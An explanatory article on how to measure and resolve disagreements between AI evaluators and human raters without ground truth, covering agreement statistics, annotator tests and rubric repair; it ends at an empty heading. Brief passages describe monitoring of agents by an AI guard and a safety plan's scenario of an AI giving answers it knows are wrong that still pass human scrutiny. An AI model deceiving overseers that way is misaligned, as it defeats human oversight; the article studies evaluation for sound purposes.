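# Resolving disagreements between AI evaluators and human raters without ground truth

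## Why AI evaluators and human raters disagree, and what is missing without ground truth

Companies that build AI systems depend on ratings to tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can check a sum but can't settle whether medical advice is sound or a refusal was reasonable, so a human rater or an AI evaluator has to read the output and judge it. Human raters may be crowdworkers, trained annotators or specialists. An AI evaluator, also called an LLM judge or autorater, is a language model used for this task. Both work from a rubric, the written criteria and scale for rating the output.

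AI evaluators and human raters often disagree. A disputed item is an output that they give conflicting ratings. Ground truth, a correct answer verified without relying on either rating, would make the dispute easy to settle, but nobody has such an answer for much of what AI systems produce.

### Where the ratings meet

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, uses ratings as the reward, which pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) warns that unreliable ratings during training reward answers that merely look good. AI evaluators now supply some of this feedback, and developers use human ratings to train and check these evaluators.

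In testing, an AI evaluator usually rates all the responses and a human checks a sample. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, had too many responses for manual annotation. An AI evaluator (Llama 3.3 70B) rated the full set, and an expert labelled a sample of 320 as a check. On the label for what the chatbot did with its original claim, the AI evaluator and the expert reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human coders reached only 0.54 with each other, so the human labels were hardly more reliable than the AI ratings they were used to check.

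After release, monitoring can combine AI evaluators with human raters. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), pairs classifiers that score content for harm with manual audits. Other designs use an AI guard to check an agent's actions and pass doubtful ones to a human reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested one such guard on 125 difficult actions. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one, which in practice leaves the decision to the reviewer.

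The human rating commonly serves as the reference label, the rating that a pipeline treats as correct. This is a convention, and the human may still be wrong.

### Three situations without ground truth

Sometimes a correct answer exists, but finding it for every item would cost too much. A specialist could trace each claim in a chatbot's answer to its source, but not for a million answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method for this case. An expensive "oracle", such as a human expert, labels a small set of items, an AI evaluator labels a much larger set, and the method uses the oracle's labels to correct the AI evaluator's. The problem in such cases is deciding which items to pay an expert to label.

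In other cases a correct answer exists but nobody can check it yet, as with a forecast about next year. Shah and colleagues plan for a more worrying case, in which an AI system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though the system has information showing they are wrong. Hiring another reviewer of the same ability does not help.

Some items have no single correct rating because the rubric allows more than one reasonable rating of the same output. This is called rating indeterminacy. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, raters had to judge whether a response omitted details that mattered for the task, and even careful annotators had different thresholds for what mattered. More ratings would show how opinions are distributed, but would not uncover a fact that everyone had missed.

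Disputed items aren't labeled to show whether they have a correct answer that is expensive to establish or no single correct answer. If a team mistakes the second kind for the first, it pays an expert for one more opinion and then records that opinion as the truth. If it makes the opposite mistake, it excuses a plain factual error as a difference of perspective.

### Four causes of conflict

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier annotation research that separates true errors from cases where raters give different but valid labels. Mistakes by human raters or AI evaluators are true errors, but unclear rubrics and differing standards cause disagreement even when neither makes a mistake.

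Human raters' mistakes are often oversights. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to medical questions, where one false statement is easy to miss among many correct ones. First-pass annotators marked each section of an answer, GPT-5 looked for further errors, and the researchers sent 834 sections, nearly all of them in dispute, to medical experts and fact-checkers. In about 70% of the comparisons between a first-pass annotator and a medical expert, the annotator had passed a section in which the expert found an error. The reverse happened in under 3%. These rates don't apply to chatbot answers in general, because the researchers chose sections that were already suspect. The experts are also fallible. When two of them judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but two people inclined to find errors would agree nearly that often by chance. Still,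 such a lopsided result is hard to explain unless the annotators missed many errors.

AI evaluators make mistakes of their own. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, found that individual AI evaluators agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, at a kappa near 0.80. Yet two AI evaluators jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that human raters had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. They were lenient towards the strongest models, whose answers a developer would most want judged strictly. They also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second AI evaluator will often confirm the first one's mistake.

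Raters can disagree because the rubric is unclear. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Both have read the answer correctly, but the rubric never settled whether an omission counts. Raters can also disagree because they work from different instructions. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, asked an AI evaluator and native speakers whether a model had noticed a key detail of a maths problem and then dropped it. The AI evaluator seemed poor at the task, with a kappa of 0.147, but most of the problem was its prompt. When the same evaluator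 received the human instructions word for word, kappa rose to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between two rounds of human raters.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when reasonable people hold different standards. In Tallam's example, a customer-service bot could offer a refund immediately or try troubleshooting first. Reviewers who disagree about which is better are disagreeing about business policy, and clearer wording helps only after someone with authority has chosen the policy. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately. Most of their disagreements were about how much risk to accept. Because the reviewers were AI personas, the result illustrates how such disagreements can arise but is weak evidence about people. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared populations of annotators and found large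 disagreement between them on individual items, so choosing which annotators to hire is partly a choice of standard.

The same disagreement counts can fit several of these causes. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, an AI evaluator and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, while the AI evaluator alone rejected 10.8% and the humans alone rejected 0.9%. Some of the answers only the AI evaluator rejected were consistent with the facts but underspecified. The AI evaluator may have been too strict, the human raters may have been too generous, or the rubric may not have specified how complete an answer had to be.

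### Why the table of ratings cannot name the erring rater

An invented example makes the difficulty exact. An AI evaluator and a human rater each pass or fail the same 1,000 responses from a chatbot:

| Invented example | Human fails | Human passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI evaluator fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| AI evaluator passes | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 responses and dispute 80. The AI evaluator fails 10% of the responses and the human 6%. It is tempting to conclude that the AI evaluator raises false alarms, or else that the human is careless. Here are four accounts of what happened, all of which produce exactly this table:

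| Account | Responses that truly fail | AI evaluator's errors | Human's errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The AI evaluator is always right | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| The human is always right | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Each is right on half of each kind of dispute | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| As in the row above, and both also pass 50 bad responses | 130 | 90 | 90 |

On the first account, the human caught only 40 of 100 bad responses. On the second, the AI evaluator caught 40 of 60 bad responses and also failed 60 good ones. Any statistic computed from the four counts has the same value in every row.

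Let *x* be the number of truly bad responses among the 60 that only the AI evaluator failed, and *y* the number among the 20 that only the human failed. On disputed items, the AI evaluator then makes 60 − *x* + *y* errors and the human makes 20 + *x* − *y*. These always add up to 80, so the AI evaluator is more accurate only if *x* − *y* exceeds 20. Errors on agreed items lower both raters' accuracy equally, so they don't affect which is better. The table doesn't include *x* or *y*, so we can't use it to determine which rater is more accurate. Someone who learned that the human had spent five seconds on each response would reasonably lean towards the first account, but that evidence comes from outside the table.

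Adding raters does not remove the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for panels of language models, and their algebra holds for human reports too. Let θ be the share of responses that truly fail, and *P*(*r*) the observed frequency of a pattern of ratings *r*, such as "AI fails, human passes". Then

*P*(*r*) = (1 − θ) *f*₀(*r*) + θ *f*₁(*r*),

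where *f*₀ gives the frequency of each pattern among good responses and *f*₁ its frequency among bad ones. Now set *f*₀ and *f*₁ both equal to *P*. The equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. In other words, raters whose ratings had nothing to do with quality could have produced the same data at any true failure rate.

Chen and colleagues show that the obvious mild assumptions do not rule this case out, even though nobody thinks real raters are that useless. For example, assuming that bad responses are at least as likely as good ones to be rated "fail" still allows the two to be equally likely, so θ can still be anything. Error rates measured elsewhere do narrow the range. If the AI evaluator fails at least a share *a* of bad responses, passes at least a share *b* of good ones, and fails a share *w* overall, then θ lies between (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *w*/*a*. In the invented example, *w*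 is 0.10. With *a* at 0.80 and *b* at 0.95, between about 53 and 125 of the 1,000 responses truly fail. That range is wide, and even this much required somebody to establish the 0.80 and the 0.95 against known answers. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes the same limit in medical testing, where comparison with an imperfect method allows no direct estimate of whether a new test is correct.

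Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that when a model and a person label a text differently, we cannot tell from the mismatch whether the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text has several defensible readings. Thirteen models and the three authors applied identical instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the authors agreed most, the models matched a given author on about 89% of the texts on which the other two agreed, and on 66% of those on which the other two split. Models and people thus tended to have trouble with the same texts, which the authors take as a sign of ambiguity. Rewriting one vague set of instructions did raise human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for several raters. The inference is plausible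 for that task but weaker as a general rule, because a text with one correct label that is hard to see would also divide people and models alike.

### How researchers test methods for this problem

Nearly every demonstration that a method can resolve such conflicts relies on known answers, though these methods are meant for cases where the answers are missing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had AI agents work together to find the crux of a dispute. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% after a standard debate. The researchers needed an answer key to calculate those percentages. Jain and colleagues, in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, scored their method against labels from high-quality human raters.

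This practice can at least weed out bad methods, since a method that fails where the answers are known should not be trusted where they are unknown. But the answer key may be faulty. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed the records on which two models had departed from the dataset's labels, and found that the annotators had erred in 10 of 35 cases for o3-mini and 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 AI evaluator designs on 600 items. On 553 of those items, at least 90% of the designs agreed, and their majority answer was used as the label. Every design had a verified answer to compare with, which makes errors less likely, but any mistake that nearly all of them shared would have counted as correct. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is more careful. It states that its "accuracy" means agreement with supplied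 labels, and it reports that humans rechecked, without seeing those labels, the items that either of two AI evaluators had apparently got wrong.

Even when the answer key is sound, the items that somebody managed to verify may be easier than the rest or different in other ways. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI evaluator's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads (the recorded steps of the agent under test), so they do not in general carry over from one agent to another. The argument is mathematical and has not yet been tested with live AI evaluators. If it holds in practice, the figures of 0.80 and 0.95 in the invented example, measured on last year's chatbot, would not justify the range of 53 to 125 for this year's.

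This kind of test is impossible when nobody can check the answer. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and suggest there may already be no good way to get them for moral questions. If a moral question has no single correct rating, a method's accuracy on it is undefined, and a high score on fact-checking is no substitute.

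## Measuring how much they disagree

A team can measure agreement without an answer key, which it would need to measure accuracy. It can count how often its AI evaluator and a human rater give the same rating, and how often two people do. It needs both counts to tell whether the AI evaluator disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other. If two careful people agree on only 70% of responses, 70% agreement between the AI evaluator and each of them is not unusual.

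### Collecting ratings that can be compared

The team first draws a random sample of the responses that the AI evaluator will rate in use. Nakamura and colleagues, for instance, took a simple random sample of 100 texts from each of their 14 political science studies. Hand-picked cases give the wrong disagreement rate. When Nakamura and colleagues later hired 165 crowdworkers, they chose the 10 texts in each study on which their models agreed most and the 10 on which the models agreed least. That works for comparing easy texts with hard ones, but the average over those 20 texts doesn't describe the whole study.

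When failures are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so a team may reasonably oversample the responses that the AI evaluator failed. It must then weight the results to match the full set. In the invented example, the AI evaluator failed 100 responses and passed 900. If people have time to rate only 200, they could rate all 100 that failed and a random 100 of those that passed, counting each of these as nine. The sample of passed responses would contain about two of the 20 that only the human fails, so the estimate of what the AI evaluator misses would depend on about two ratings.

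Several people and the AI evaluator then rate every sampled response blind, without seeing one another's ratings. They need the same instructions, which Beesetty's AI evaluator at first lacked. Nakamura and colleagues also avoided discussing difficult cases, because discussion would have given the people information that the models lacked. This makes the comparison fair but lowers the human standard, because coders of texts normally train together and reconcile their differences on a pilot batch. Nakamura and colleagues concede that a trained team would probably have agreed more than they did.

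The resulting table should list each person's rating under their identifier, since a majority vote hides how people split. Recording their reasons also helps. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide from Google, describes a slogan for a children's brand that is meant to sound loud and fun. The human rater fails "Experiencing the prehistoric era" and notes that it is too formal for children. If the AI evaluator passes the slogan, the team can see from the note what to look at.

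The last step is to compare AI–human agreement with human–human agreement. Many teams measure the AI evaluator against the raters' majority vote, which is steadier than any one rater's judgments. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that individual raters also disagree with the majority. Measuring the AI this way therefore makes its agreement look too high next to the agreement between individual raters. A fair comparison uses the AI's agreement with each rater and the raters' agreement with each other, both averaged over the raters.

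### Four measures on the same 1,000 responses

In the invented example, the AI evaluator and the human both failed 40 responses and both passed 880. The AI evaluator alone failed 60 and the human alone failed 20.

Percent agreement is the share of responses with matching ratings: (40 + 880) / 1,000, or 92%.

Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck. Imagine that both raters kept their overall failure rates, 10% for the AI evaluator and 6% for the human, but handed out their ratings at random. They would both fail a response 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6% of the time and both pass it 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% of the time, which makes 85.2% agreement by chance. Kappa is the achieved share of the remaining room for improvement:

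κ = (0.920 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.46.

These two measures treat the raters alike, so they don't show whether the raters disagree more about fails or passes. To find out, a team picks one rater as the reference. Positive percent agreement is the share of the reference's fails that the other rater also fails ("positive" here means that a rater found a problem). With the human as reference, it is 40 / 60, or 67%. Negative percent agreement is the same share for passes, which is 880 / 940, or 94%. With the AI evaluator as reference, the two figures become 40% and 98%.

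Medical statisticians use these names when the reference may be wrong, and reserve "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with the truth. The distinction is worth keeping for AI evaluators, because the human rater may be wrong. The AI evaluator failed 40 of the 60 responses that the human failed, but it may not have caught two-thirds of the bad responses.

### What rare failures do to the numbers

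Compare the AI evaluator in the example with a useless one that passes everything:

| Measure, with the human as reference | AI evaluator in the example | Evaluator that passes everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0 |
| Positive percent agreement | 67% | 0% |
| Negative percent agreement | 94% | 100% |

The useless evaluator has the higher percent agreement but the lower kappa. However, kappa also depends on how many responses the human fails. Suppose the human failed half of the responses instead of 6%, and the AI evaluator still caught 67% of those fails and matched 94% of the passes. Percent agreement would fall to about 80% while kappa would rise to about 0.60, even though the AI evaluator's behavior on each kind of response hadn't changed. So a kappa from a batch with many failures isn't comparable with one from a batch with few.

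Positive percent agreement doesn't shift with the failure rate in this way, but it is based on few cases. If the evaluator catches 40 of the 60 responses that the human failed, a standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 77%. A sample of 100 responses would contain only about six that the human failed, and one changed rating would move the figure by about 17 points.

Kappa is designed for two raters who have rated the same items. When there are three or more raters, or some raters skipped items, researchers commonly use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is calculated from everyone's pooled ratings. In the invented example, the two raters gave 2,000 ratings, of which 160 were fails, so two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ 14.7% of the time. The raters actually differed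 on 8% of responses, so alpha is 1 − 0.080 / 0.147, again about 0.46. Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement, so that on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

Like kappa, alpha can be low when failures are rare, even if raters usually agree. When Nakamura and colleagues labelled texts about fiscal policy, pairs of them agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73. On texts about commercial issues, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, pairs agreed 90% of the time but alpha was only 0.37. They warn that with 100 texts of this kind, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically. A report that prints the four counts, rather than a single measure, lets readers calculate any of them.

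### What happens when people disagree too

Nakamura and colleagues used alpha to compare 13 models with the three authors. In the seven studies where the authors agreed best, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the authors averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Anyone who hadn't measured how well the people agreed would take an alpha of 0.35 between a model and a person as a sign of a bad model.

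The texts that divided the authors also tended to divide the models, in both the less reliable studies and the more reliable ones described earlier. In the less reliable studies, the models matched a given author on about 81% of the texts where the other two authors agreed and 65% of those where they split. Disagreement among the 13 models, measured from 0 (all gave the same label) to 0.5 (they divided evenly), averaged about 0.08 where the three authors were unanimous and about 0.25 where they were not. Crowdworkers followed the same pattern, although they agreed with the authors considerably less than the models did.

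The three authors are a small and unusual group of human raters, so they compared their labels with the original annotators' in three studies and with subject specialists' in two. They found no systematic sign that they disagreed with these raters more than with each other. The instructions might also have favored models, because the authors drafted them from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models under test. However, the main findings held in three studies for which the authors could use the original, more detailed instructions.

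The result is a good reason to measure human–human agreement before blaming the AI evaluator. It doesn't show that an AI evaluator with human-level agreement is interchangeable with a person, because the evaluator's errors can still run in one direction, as with the leniency towards strong models in *CulturalRiddles*. To detect this bias, a team has to calculate positive and negative percent agreement separately for each model or type of response.

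### How many people should rate each response

With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to look for the best split. They fitted statistical distributions to real sets of human ratings, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. From these distributions they simulated ratings by humans and by two models, one built to be worse than the other. They then varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to find the smallest total number of ratings at which a significance test detected the difference between the models.

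The answer depended on the measure. One measure, accuracy, counted how often a model's label matched the most common human rating. Another, total variation, compared the model's whole spread of ratings with the human spread. These were the smallest sufficient budgets when the two models differed by a fairly large amount:

| Dataset | To compare accuracy | To compare the spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
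| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Collecting many ratings on only a few items made comparisons based on accuracy less reliable. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings on toxic comments, the better model scored higher in 86% of runs when 2,500 comments had one rating each, but in only 41% when 25 comments had 100 ratings each.

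In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's own account of the study, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than 10 are often necessary. That is right for measuring the spread of opinion, but for accuracy the study's own figures in these three datasets favour one or two. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. This is consistent with the finding by Pandita and colleagues that, when the simulated models differed only slightly, going from one rating per item to 10 made even the spread comparison less reliable, and the benefit came only after that. Adding a second rater per item may therefore reduce the number of items that can be rated without providing enough ratings to measure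 the spread.

The budget of about 1,000 ratings is probably optimistic. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their simulator against newly collected data, and 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, too few to represent everything people post. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds the behaviour of individual raters to the calculation and finds that significant results then require a larger budget, though it still recommends many ratings per item.

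A team with an AI evaluator therefore needs to decide which question it wants to answer before it buys ratings. To test whether the evaluator catches the failures that most people see, the team needs ratings of many responses, especially if failures are rare. At a 6% failure rate, 25 responses contain about one or two failures. The team needs many ratings of the same response if it wants to know whether the evaluator disagrees with people on the responses that people also disagree about among themselves.

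### The alternative annotator test

None of the measures so far has a passing mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The test assumes that nobody has the correct answers, so it uses the raters' collective ratings instead.

1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who match the AI evaluator's rating, and the share who match the rating of the person set aside.
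2. Credit the item to whichever of the two has the higher share. A tie counts for both.
3. Let ρ_AI be the share of all items credited to the AI evaluator and ρ_H the share credited to the person. The AI evaluator beats that person if a *t*-test shows that ρ_AI is greater than ρ_H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the fact that people cost more.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests at once.
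5. The AI evaluator passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The size of this allowance can change the result, as an invented example shows. Three people each grade the same 100 responses as pass or fail. They are unanimous on 85, and the AI evaluator contradicts them on 15 of those. On the other 15 responses one person dissents, each of them five times, and the AI evaluator sides with the majority. It therefore departs from the majority 15 times, and each person does so five times. For every person, ρ_AI is 0.85 and ρ_H is 0.95. With ε at 0.2, ρ_AI has to exceed 0.75, so the AI evaluator beats all three people, but with ε at 0.1 it has to exceed 0.85, so the AI evaluator beats none.

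So a pass can mean that the model is somewhat worse but worth it for the price. That trade may be sensible, but it involves money and risk, and the team should decide on it before seeing the results. In the paper's experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

The same arithmetic shows that the test is lenient when people disagree. With three people and two possible ratings, a response can count against the AI evaluator only if all three people give it the same rating. If they split, the evaluator either agrees with the majority and scores better than the dissenter, or agrees with the dissenter and ties every comparison.

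Rare failures cause a worse problem. Suppose all three people fail the same five responses out of 100 and pass the rest. An evaluator that passes everything loses the comparison on those five and ties on the other 95, so ρ_AI is 0.95 and ρ_H is 1. It passes the test even with ε at 0.1, although it found none of the bad responses. Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a dataset of summaries. People gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Only Mistral 7B did well on that criterion, and it was the one model that gave nearly every summary the top score. They propose a version of the test that gives more weight to items with rare labels, and a team looking for rare failures should use it.

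The authors ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Those pass rates are out of date, but the variation within tasks is still useful. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour and struggled with questions about shape. A single verdict for the whole task would have hidden this difference, so they advise testing each criterion separately.

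Passing the test doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because the test rewards agreement with the other people, whether or not they are right. The paper proves that, for categorical ratings, an evaluator that always reproduces the majority vote gets a perfect score. An AI evaluator that noticed an error all the people had overlooked would lose credit for it, and Cecil and Freedman's medical annotators overlooked many errors. Weak raters also make the test easier to pass, so the paper recommends that researchers publish human–human agreement. Failing the test doesn't prove that the AI evaluator is bad either, because the test often can't reach statistical significance when the people are inconsistent with one another.

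The test also needs items rated by the same people, but in many datasets the raters vary from item to item. *AltRA-Test* offers a variant for these datasets that checks whether replacing a human annotator with an AI evaluator lowers agreement across all the ratings below the level among the humans.

### Google's advice on auditing AI evaluators

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing AI evaluators that draws on several of these measures. Lagonsin (2026) describes the guidance's three parts in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, an article in the trade publication IT Brief.

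The team first measures stability by running the AI evaluator several times on the same output and calculating how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. This check is easy to run because it needs no human raters, but stable scores don't show that the evaluator is accurate, since one that passes every output would also be perfectly stable.

The second recommendation is to compare the AI evaluator with expert human ratings, using a measure corrected for chance. Google recommends this because, as the table above shows, when most outputs are good, a lenient evaluator agrees with people nearly all the time and still misses the errors. Kappa corrects for chance, but positive percent agreement shows the leniency more directly because it reflects how many of the experts' fails the AI evaluator missed.

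The third part uses more than one evaluator. A team can give each evaluator a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. It can also run at least two different models on the same output and watch for divergence, which Google says can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. Divergence is a useful sign of a problem, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the evaluations are sound, because the models may share errors, as the AI evaluators in *CulturalRiddles* did.

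## Finding the cause and repairing the rating task

A team can't tell what to fix from a low agreement score alone. If the AI evaluator misjudged the responses, the team needs a better evaluator or a better prompt. If the rubric never specified whether an omission counts as a failure, even an excellent evaluator will keep disagreeing with human raters. The team has to read the disputed items to find out which problem it has.

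### Sorting disputed items by cause

The invented example has 80 disputed items, few enough for someone to read them all. A team with thousands can sample each kind of dispute separately, to make sure it reads enough of the responses that only the human failed, which are less common than those that only the AI evaluator failed. The reader needs the response, the rubric, whatever else the raters saw, and both ratings with the reasons for them. Labelling the ratings A and B at random helps, because the reader might favour a rating they know came from a person.

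For each item, the reader works through four questions and stops at the first that explains the dispute:

1. Did the raters have different instructions or different material?
2. Does either reason contain a plain mistake, such as overlooking a sentence in the response?
3. Does the rubric fail to settle the case?
4. Do the raters understand the case in the same way but disagree about how much risk or incompleteness to accept?

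"Cannot tell" has to be an allowed answer. A second reader should sort the same items independently, because a category that two readers can't apply consistently is a poor basis for a repair.

Differences in the material that an AI evaluator and a human rater see can have very large effects. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models whether answers cited technical standards that were still in force. Forty-eight of the answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. For 24 of these, the researchers deleted the replacement from a register of standards, so the register listed the old standard as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of those 24 when it had only the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but only one when the researchers added the line from the incomplete register. A person who had read only the standards would disagree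 with Gemini on nearly all of these answers, and rewriting the rubric would not help.

A reply form that has only "pass" and "fail" can hide the cause of a dispute. In the same experiment, Gemini passed the other 23 answers without comment. The researchers then added a code for conflicts between the register and the documents, and Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 answers. The other three models used it rarely or never. The reasons a model gives are clues at best, because it can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the rating.

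Patterns across many disputes are usually more informative than any single item:

| Pattern in the disputes | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all run in one direction | One rater is stricter, or has a rule or material that the other lacks | Give both the same instructions and material, then add examples of borderline ratings |
| Many fall under one line of the rubric | The line is vague or doesn't cover the case | Rewrite the line and rate new items |
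| People split on the same items | Several ratings are reasonable, people hold different standards, or the items are hard | Ask raters for every rating they consider reasonable |
| They are scattered, and people agree with one another | The AI evaluator is making mistakes | Test another prompt or model |

Each pattern of disagreement has more than one possible cause. In the invented example, the AI evaluator failed 60 responses that the human passed, and the human failed 20 that the evaluator passed. This could mean that the evaluator is strict or that the human is careless. The team can test its diagnosis by making the repair and checking whether that kind of dispute becomes rarer on new items.

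### Disputes that cluster in one place

A study of references written by AI models shows how much of the disagreement can come from gaps in the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had three models with web search produce references for 931 papers. Simple matching rules settled about 94% of the fields, such as the year or the title. For the rest, an AI evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, decided what kind of error the model had made. "Partial" meant that the entry overlapped with the right answer, "substituted" that it came from a different paper, and "fabricated" that it had no identifiable source. A person independently labelled 521 of these fields and disagreed with the evaluator on 102:

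| | Human: partial | Human: substituted | Human: fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI evaluator: partial | 252 | 12 | 1 |
| AI evaluator: substituted | 16 | 69 | 13 |
| AI evaluator: fabricated | 44 | 16 | 98 |

In the table, the AI evaluator chose "fabricated" and the human "partial" on 44 fields, while the reverse happened once. Of those 44 disagreements, 37 concerned the entry type, the field that records whether a work is a journal article, a conference paper or something else. When a model entered the catch-all type "misc" for a journal article, the evaluator called it fabricated, while the human called it partial because "misc" is imprecise but not invented. The two raters agreed on only 2 of the 39 entry types in the sample. The evaluator's criteria gave examples of partial matches for authors, venues, titles, pages, years and DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers), but none for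 entry types.

DOIs accounted for another 29 disputes. A model often gave the DOI of a paper's preprint instead of the DOI of the published version. The evaluator treated this as a substitution from a different paper, but the human recognised two versions of the same work and chose "partial". Rao and Callison-Burch attribute all 29 disputes to this pattern and conclude that two patterns explain 66 of the 102 disagreements.

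Their table doesn't quite support that figure. The whole sample has only 16 fields that the evaluator labelled "substituted" and the human labelled "partial", so the preprint pattern can explain at most 16 of the 29 disputes. They also mention a few DOI disputes in the opposite direction, where the evaluator saw two similar identifiers and missed that they belonged to different papers. A new rule about preprints would not prevent those mistakes. The two fields do contain 66 of the disputes, but the two patterns explain at most 53 of them.

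That is still about half of all the disagreement, and adding two sentences to the criteria might remove most of it. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for all fields and 0.84 without the two most disputed ones. This is weak evidence that the added sentences would help, because leaving out the most disputed fields was bound to raise agreement. Adding the sentences and running the evaluator again on new references would be a better test. The study also had only one human rater for these fields, so we don't know whether a second person would have understood "partial" in the same way. This uncertainty affects what the study can claim about invented references, since the evaluator labelled 158 of the sampled fields as fabricated and the human labelled 112.

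Disputes can also cluster because the reference label is wrong. In a separate case study, Shah, Kakade and Patel used an AI pipeline to build an answer key for invented applications to install rooftop solar panels in India. For each application, the key gave the decision, the stage at which the application failed if it was rejected, and the clauses behind the outcome. Two of the authors worked out the answers and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the key. Their outcome differed from the key's in 18 of 60 cases, 13 over whether to approve the application and five over the stage at which it failed.

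In the cases that the authors inspected, the answer key was usually based on only one rule. The readers had found a second clause, often in a newer regulation, that also decided the case. In one example, the key listed an application as approved because it met a limit on transformer capacity, but the readers rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation. An AI evaluator that had found the same clause would have been marked wrong against this key.

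The human readers were not an ideal standard either. None was a legal professional. On 20 cases that two of them labelled, they agreed on the decision 80% of the time but on the exact set of deciding clauses only 15% of the time. Some of the differences were only in notation, such as "4.2" against "4(2)", and in other cases several sets of clauses supported the same outcome. The paper excluded the 18 disputed cases and treated the whole case study as descriptive. This was cautious, but it probably left an easier set, because cases that depended on a second clause were the most likely to be excluded.

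### Accepting the reasons but not the score

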